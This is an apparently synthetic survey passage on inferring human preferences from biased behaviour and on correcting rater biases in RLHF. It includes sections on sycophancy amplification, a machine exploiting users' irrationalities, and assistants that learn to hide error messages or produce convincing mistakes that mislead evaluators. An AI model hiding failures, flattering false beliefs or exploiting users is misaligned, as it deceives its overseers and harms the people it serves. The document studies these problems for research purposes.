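An analyst may know that someone is impatient without knowing how impatient they are. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who foresee their own present bias, as Beth does. They show that choices usually determine both the ordinary discount factor and the extra weight on the present, but that the estimates are imprecise. The usual method assumes that some circumstances don't affect a person's immediate payoffs, and such circumstances provide little information about the preference reversals that define present bias. Alice's change of mind at the door is much better evidence, if the analyst has a record of her route as well as where she ate.

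Inattention can also distort choices. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan as if some objects on the road weren't there. A driver pays attention to an object if doing so improves her plan enough to justify the effort, but habit also affects what she notices. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice, and an analyst who assumes she noticed it might conclude that she doesn't mind skidding.

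Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. Their estimates of how much a driver tended to ignore traffic cones were accurate, but their estimates for parked cars were less so. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, so drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits. The most dangerous habits may therefore be the hardest to detect in ordinary driving. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real road layouts recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, again with simulated drivers.

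### How accurate must the bias model be?

No bias model will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can cause a very large one. Their example amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst sees her choose 1 once and infers that she likes high settings. But suppose that people who like low settings have a quirk that makes them a billion times more drawn to settings extremely close to 1. That range can be so narrow that they hardly ever choose from it, so a model that omits the quirk describes them almost perfectly. An analyst who knew about the quirk would instead infer from the same choice that the person likes low settings.

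Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and they prove that the error stays bounded under two conditions:

- *Only one reward function fits the behaviour best.*
- *Behaviour responds steadily to the reward.* As the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Technically, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount *c* as the reward changes.

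If θ\* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person faces. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error.

The second condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The limit on the error can also be too loose to help. In one of their experiments, a simulated walker has five actions, rewards of at most 4 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the model uses 0.97 instead, their formula limits D only to about 667, and so the squared error to about 1,333/*c*. The inferred reward had to lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9 anyway, and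 the limit helps only if *c* is above about 150.

The errors were much smaller in the experiments themselves. In one, ten human players had to land a spacecraft on a pad in a computer game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers knew where the pad was, and tested how well a program could locate it from the way people flew. The program's estimates steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from near-perfect flying towards an imitation of the players. This is encouraging, but they moved the model in a straight line towards the players' actual behaviour. Someone improving a model of human behaviour in practice might correct one error and expose another that had been cancelling it out.

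*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a much wider range of reward functions and reaches more pessimistic conclusions. With unlimited data, a Boltzmann model with the wrong *b* still ranks every course of action correctly, because the error only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If the analyst only needs to know the best course of action, the model works for anyone who takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Alice doesn't do this at the door of the doughnut shop. A model that assumes perfect planning is not robust to any error, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor.

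Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny mistake in the discount factor can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose Alice can cut through a market hall that takes one step to cross. Imagine that entering it gives her 950 units of pleasure and leaving it costs her 1,000. If she multiplies whatever happens a step later by 0.95, the two cancel:

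$$950 - 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 0$$

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can't tell whether Alice has these feelings, because under that assumption they would never affect her route. His inferred reward function might include them, but if the right factor is 0.96, they make the hall worth 950 − 960 = −10, and a machine acting on them would keep her out of it for no reason. With bigger feelings, a smaller mistake would do the same damage. If the penalty on leaving were 100,000, an error of only 0.0001 in the factor would be enough. This is a problem for machine learning because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, researchers often treat the discount factor as a setting to tune and not as a fact about the person.

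Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Under that measure, doubling every reward can count as a large error even though it doesn't change what a person should do, and a set of very small rewards counts as close to its exact opposite. They add that in most real cases, more than one reward function ties for the best fit to the data.

Still, nobody has such feelings about a market hall. The two sets of results differ largely because Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there could be no strange pair of feelings that cancel out. Extra knowledge can also rule out such pairs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward can be identified exactly if the analyst knows some way of behaving that is worth zero on average in every situation. If walking is worth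 nothing in itself wherever Alice is, leaving the hall can't cost her 1,000. So an analyst who isn't sure of the bias model should keep the list of possible goals short and have independent reasons for including each one.

### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a city tries several restaurants before settling on a favourite, and her early choices reflect her curiosity more than her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer while she is still learning, if the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

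They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* learner applies the Boltzmann rule to her reward estimates, which gradually approach the true rewards.

| What the observer wants to find | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
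| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann chooser with her rewards would pick each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward from every option | Impossible | Possible |

An observer can predict that a no-regret learner's best option is whatever she chose last time. If her total loss over 100 dinners is at most 10, and no single choice can lose more than 1, the observer's predictions lose at most 11 in total.

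A short example proves that an observer cannot always recover a learner's full preferences from her choices. A learner who eats at the same restaurant every night may love it and dislike all the others, or she may like every restaurant equally. She has no regret in either case, so the observer cannot tell which is true, however many dinners they watch. If that restaurant closes, a machine that has identified only her best option has no basis for recommending another.

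A Boltzmann learner also visits the places she likes less, and the observer can infer how much less she likes them from how often she goes. Suppose she has gone to three restaurants on 60%, 30% and 10% of evenings. With *b* = 1, the observer estimates each reward by taking the logarithm of its share and subtracting the average of the three logarithms, which gives 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if she learns fast enough and keeps visiting all three, because her early mistakes count for less and less. The error can be large for a restaurant she hardly ever visits. The observer must also know *b*, and can learn only how the rewards compare, not whether she enjoys eating out at all.

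The open question about a Boltzmann learner's best option is narrower than it appears in the table, because only a particular rate of improvement is still a conjecture. The proven result already gives some guarantee for a choice like this, where one dinner doesn't affect the next. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the real best one.

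Neither kind of learner has a lasting bias. If Alice stops for a doughnut every evening, she never becomes a no-regret learner as judged by the preferences she has at home. An observer who assumes that her last choice was her best one will keep recommending doughnuts.

### Could a machine exploit the bias model?

A machine that knows when Alice gives in to temptation could help her by suggesting Beth's detour, or exploit her by sending a doughnut voucher as she reaches the door. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values. A machine that knows only their irrationalities can achieve its goal without giving them anything, while one that knows only their values has to offer them something they want.

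They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ<sub>R</sub> is how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> is how far it is from the user's weaknesses. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. A service that knew everything about its users and wanted them to finish videos succeeded 77% of the time and left them worse off, at about −2.4 a day. One that picked whatever suited their preferences best succeeded only 46% of the time but left them better off, at about +3.

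The simulation supports only part of the argument. At first, the service that knew users' weaknesses did them more harm than the one that knew their preferences. But every service that was trying to get videos watched left its users worse off, including the one that started out knowing only their preferences, so in this simulation knowing what people value doesn't ensure that a machine will benefit them. As the services learned more from what people watched, their results all moved towards −2.4, and the initial difference disappeared. Preferences and weaknesses also affect watching in exactly the same way in the formula, so the simulation can't show which is easier to exploit in reality.

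The service's goal made a bigger and more lasting difference than the information it had. Information about people's weaknesses could help a service designed to benefit them. Take two videos that suit a user equally well, with Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.05, so that watching either is worth 5. The first also matches her weaknesses perfectly, for example with a cliffhanger, so she finishes it 95% of the time and gains 4.8 on average. The second matches them less closely, with Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.5, so she finishes it 58% of the time and gains 2.9. A service designed to benefit her should therefore choose the first.

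Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. That would be safer while a machine's goals are still wrong or unfinished, the period that worries them most. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, so the machine would need another source, such as asking people, and their answers can be biased too. A developer who uses a bias model could keep it in the part of the system that works out what Alice wants, and out of the part that decides when to send her messages. This wouldn't fully protect her, because a system rewarded for selling doughnuts can still learn when the vouchers work from her purchases.

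## Correcting the human comparisons that train language models

Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are sure vitamin C cures colds and asks how much to take. One draft answer agrees and suggests a dose, while another explains that vitamin C doesn't cure colds. A rater picks the one that agrees. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many thousands of such comparisons determine what the chatbot learns to say. The data records only which answer the rater picked, so it doesn't show whether they didn't know the facts, liked the friendlier tone, or paid more attention to the answer that came first.

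### Order and length

The order in which two answers appear is a frame, because swapping them changes neither answer. Most recent measurements of its effect concern AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of human raters, and the results vary widely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved one judge's score on a test by 46.2 points. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI judges agreed with human labels 63% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69% when it came second. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a much smaller effect. When judges ranked five answers at a time, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position.

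An analyst can correct for order by showing each pair both ways round. Suppose answer A beats answer B 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Let *g* be A's advantage in reward and *d* the advantage of coming first. With *b* = 1, the Boltzmann choice rule gives

$$g + d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}, \qquad g - d = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}$$

so *g* is 0.22 and *d* is 0.63. A is slightly better, but coming first is worth almost three times as much as the difference in quality. The same *d* would matter much less if A were clearly better. With a *g* of 3, swapping the answers would only move A's share from 97% to 91%. This fits the finding, reported in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that order sways AI judges most when the answers are close in quality.

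A judge that isn't affected by the order of the options can still prefer worse ones. *DIAL* (2026) therefore removes the order effect first, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to determine how much to rely on the judge.

Length is harder to correct for. In *Democratic Preference Alignment*, the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons, but it may sometimes have won because it explained more. Subtracting the whole effect of length would treat that extra explanation as worthless. A fairer test would be to pad some answers without adding content and see whether they win more often.

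### Ratings that change with the wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. That person may not have known enough about reactors to see that the two requests were equivalent.

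In another dataset, PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases like this, in which a person's scores for identical content were at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to measure. In 14 others, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model first at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, and other researchers might classify the cases differently.

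The rater never had a preference about greetings for a correction to recover, so a developer should drop those labels. The rating of the Kanye West answer is still some evidence of what the rater cares about, much as the tenant's choice between two flats was.

Averaging over more raters doesn't solve the problem, because the inconsistent ones also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because filtering for consistency may partly select strict raters. Someone who scores every request at 100, for example, is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward function. They also point out that consistency checks can't reveal when raters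 understand the question differently, for instance if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting.

### Agreeable answers and safe ones

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers are more likely to prefer those that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In its model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*sr*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *s* is how strongly training favours high rewards.

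Suppose raters choose an answer that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. With *b* = 1, the fitted reward favours agreement by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the model agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training, and *s* is 5, it will afterwards agree

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.5^5}{0.3 \times 1.5^5 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

or 76% of the time. This example gives every agreeing answer the same reward. When rewards vary, agreement increases if the average of *e*<sup>*sr*</sup> is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. A few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can therefore be enough, even if most of them score badly.

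Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the rate at 30%. The model would still endorse false beliefs as often as it did before training.

Raters may also choose an answer because it feels safer to approve. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed they were teaching an AI system. This resembles the responsibility utility that Comerford and Lades describe. A rater who finds a frank answer about drug doses useful may still pick the refusal to avoid being responsible for approving the frank one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tries to separate helpfulness from these concerns by telling raters to score it without regard to safety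 or "moral responsibility", but the instruction can't stop people feeling responsible. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot should behave, rather than which answer a rater would like to receive, may also want raters to take their responsibility seriously.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions could also change what raters prefer, but they have not yet tested this. If the raters all work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, in which case comparing the raters with one another won't reveal the change.

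### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues try to correct for such biases by letting the rationality parameter *b* vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which *b* falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and *k* was 30, so a *D* of 0.2 gives a *b* of almost 1, while a *D* of 0.5 gives only 0.05. A comparison with a *b* close to zero has little effect on the fitted rewards.

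One of their examples is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Suppose three raters make this mistake and a fourth doesn't. With *b* = 1 throughout, the fitted reward puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judge gives the three mistaken choices a *D* of 0.5 and the correct one 0.2, the right answer leads by about 2.5.

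For their main test, Horter and colleagues used questions designed to reveal 29 biases in language models. They reduced each question to one sound answer and one biased answer, then created labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these labels and tested it on 2,900 new questions. It gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. They repeated the test with other proportions of biased labels:

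| Sound labels : biased labels | Sound answers with *b* fixed at 1 | Sound answers with *b* adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, adjusting *b* raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed weight. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The average of 67.6% therefore covers many biases that the method nearly eliminated and a few that it hardly affected.

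It also matters that the judge assesses the rater's choice and not just the question. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues reduced *b* for every comparison on a question likely to cause bias. This worked no better than a fixed weight, presumably because it also discounted raters who got a tricky question right.

No human rater helped create these labels, and every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct errors, but not that it can recover tastes. If a rater prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one, the judge has no correct answer to check against, and it could easily mistake an unusual taste for a bias.

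The simulated labels also favoured the wrong answer to every question in the main test, so the information about which answer was right had to come from the judge. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong. They compared their method with fixed and random weights, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so it isn't clear what the human labels would add.

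The method can only give a biased choice less weight. If all four raters had given the wrong answer about Linda, that answer would still have won, however small their weights. Prospect theory's correction instead estimates what someone would have said without the bias.

### When raters can't see everything

A rater can be perfectly rational and still reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is hidden. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only a log. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and the rater thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure 10% of the time and no attempt the other 90% (the numbers are invented):

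| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value the rater gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | 6 | Success | 6 |
| It failed and the error was shown | −2 | An error | −2 |
| It failed and the error was hidden | −4 | Nothing | −0.4 |
| The assistant didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −0.4 |

Trying and showing any error is worth 2 on average. Trying and hiding any error is worth 1, but the rater values it at half of 6 minus half of 0.4, or 2.8. Training will therefore favour hiding errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to suspect a hidden failure in more than half of the cases where the log is empty.

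In general, let G(*s*) be the true value of a course of events *s*, O(*s*) what the rater sees of it, and B the rater's beliefs about what happened. RLHF then learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

and training maximises how good things look, G<sub>obs</sub>, and not how good they are, G. Lang and colleagues prove what goes wrong when the two goals conflict, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater. Take a way of behaving that is truly best but doesn't look best, and another that looks best but isn't. Compared with the first, the second must show at least one of these faults:

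- *Deceptive inflation.* The rater overestimates its value by more on average, and it looks better as a result. Hiding errors is an example.
- *Overjustification.* The rater underestimates its value by less on average, but its true value is lower. For example, an assistant may print a long log that nobody wants, because a suspicious rater would otherwise think it hadn't tried.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater's estimates, and the proof doesn't require the assistant to have any intention to deceive.

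A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can build them into the choice rule. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, this led to the best behaviour in three. The method can't always work. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the developer can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the rater's choices. A reward function that wildly overvalues success with errors hidden would fit those choices as well as the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

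Later experiments found a similar problem with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training increased evaluators' approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely made the programs more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they became more likely to accept wrong programs. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would only teach the model to produce more convincing mistakes. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap evaluations with some expensive ones in which the rater sees everything. The fully informed raters would play the same role as the pharmacists in the aspirin study.

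### Training the raters or changing the question

A developer can try to get people to follow the choice rule instead of adjusting the rule to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a delivery car loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these scores, then compared pairs of short clips of the game.

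Suppose the car makes three moves in one clip and collects two coins, but heads away from its destination. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination without collecting anything. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, although the second shows better driving. A rater can reasonably prefer either, but an algorithm built on the assumption that people count points will infer the wrong preferences from a rater who judges the driving.

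Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people to count points and others to judge how far each clip fell short of the best possible driving. With only ten people in each group, both kinds of training brought choices significantly closer to the intended rule. When people applied their training to a new game, only those taught to count points still followed their rule more closely than untrained people. The researchers suspect the harder rule had tired the others out.

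Changing the question takes less effort. People were significantly more likely to count points when asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" than when asked the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, though each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people consider where the car ended up made them judge its decisions instead. This suggests that developers should test a new wording before relying on it.

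Following the rule more closely didn't always help either. People trained to count points did so consistently, but in the original game their choices produced worse reward functions than the choices of untrained people. The points in a short clip can leave out too much about what matters later.

Because the researchers assigned the scores, they knew what the raters were supposed to want. But people comparing chatbot answers bring their own values, and training them might change those values as well as how they express them. Asking raters which answer is more accurate, instead of which they prefer, might reduce the appeal of agreeable answers. It wouldn't help when a rater shares a false belief that an answer repeats, such as that vitamin C cures colds.

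### Training that keeps the bias

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used prospect theory to remove biases from people's answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses a version of the theory's value function in training, so that the model learns to produce answers that people will perceive as valuable. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

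Let *r* measure how much more likely the model has become to give a particular answer (the logarithm of the new probability over the old one), and let *z*<sub>0</sub> be a reference point based on the average change across answers. KTO maximises

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(c\,(r - z_0)) & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(c\,(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

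where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *c* controls how quickly it flattens out. Both the reference point and the flattening follow prospect theory.

Although KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, it has no loss aversion by default, because both λs, its weights on good and bad examples, are set to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually worked best when the good examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing abusive language. They acknowledge that a curve estimated from gambles for money is almost certainly wrong for text.

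In one comparison, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of maths problems, while a model trained with a popular comparison-based method solved 40.0%. KTO is therefore a useful training method, but this result doesn't show that the curve describes how people value answers. KTO's success may owe more to the flat ends of the curve, which reduce the influence of labels that strongly conflict with what the model currently does. With *c* = 0.1, a good answer whose *r* is 50 below the reference point has about 3% as much influence on training as one at the reference point. This protects the model from some mislabelled answers without a judge like Horter and colleagues', but it can also make the model ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

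Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) also add prospect theory's distorted probabilities in *Humanline*. With suitable data, their version matched slower methods that keep generating new answers during training. They had to assume that people misperceive a model's output the same way they misperceive the odds of a gamble.

Whether to keep a bias depends on what the answers are for. How good an answer feels is a large part of its value when someone wants a comforting message, but not when they want to know how much of a medicine to take.

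### Overruling what people said

Horter and colleagues admit that letting a language model decide what is true, despite people's explicit feedback, risks paternalism. But they say their method reinterprets feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts save people time and effort but shouldn't be passed on unthinkingly to a machine, especially since its users may barely question its answers.

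That is a good reply for the Linda problem, since nobody's values could make the mistaken answer right. It is weaker for some other tendencies they mention, such as loss aversion and impatience, which people may stand by on reflection. And experiments can show that people often make mistakes in a certain kind of situation without showing that a particular person made one.

Whose judgment is overruled also matters. A paid rater who compares answers for other people's benefit has little reason to complain if a developer discounts an error in their reasoning. A user whose own feedback trains their chatbot has more reason to, because they may have to live with a chatbot that treats what they said as a mistake.

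A developer could reduce this risk by sending suspect comparisons back to the people who made them, with the judge's reason for doubting each one. Someone who had misjudged the odds about Linda could change their answer, and someone who liked the gentler reply could keep their answer at full weight. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised many of their choices when they had a similar opportunity. Asking again costs money, so a developer might ask about only a random sample of the suspect comparisons. If people stood by most choices of a certain kind, the judge should stop treating such choices as biased.
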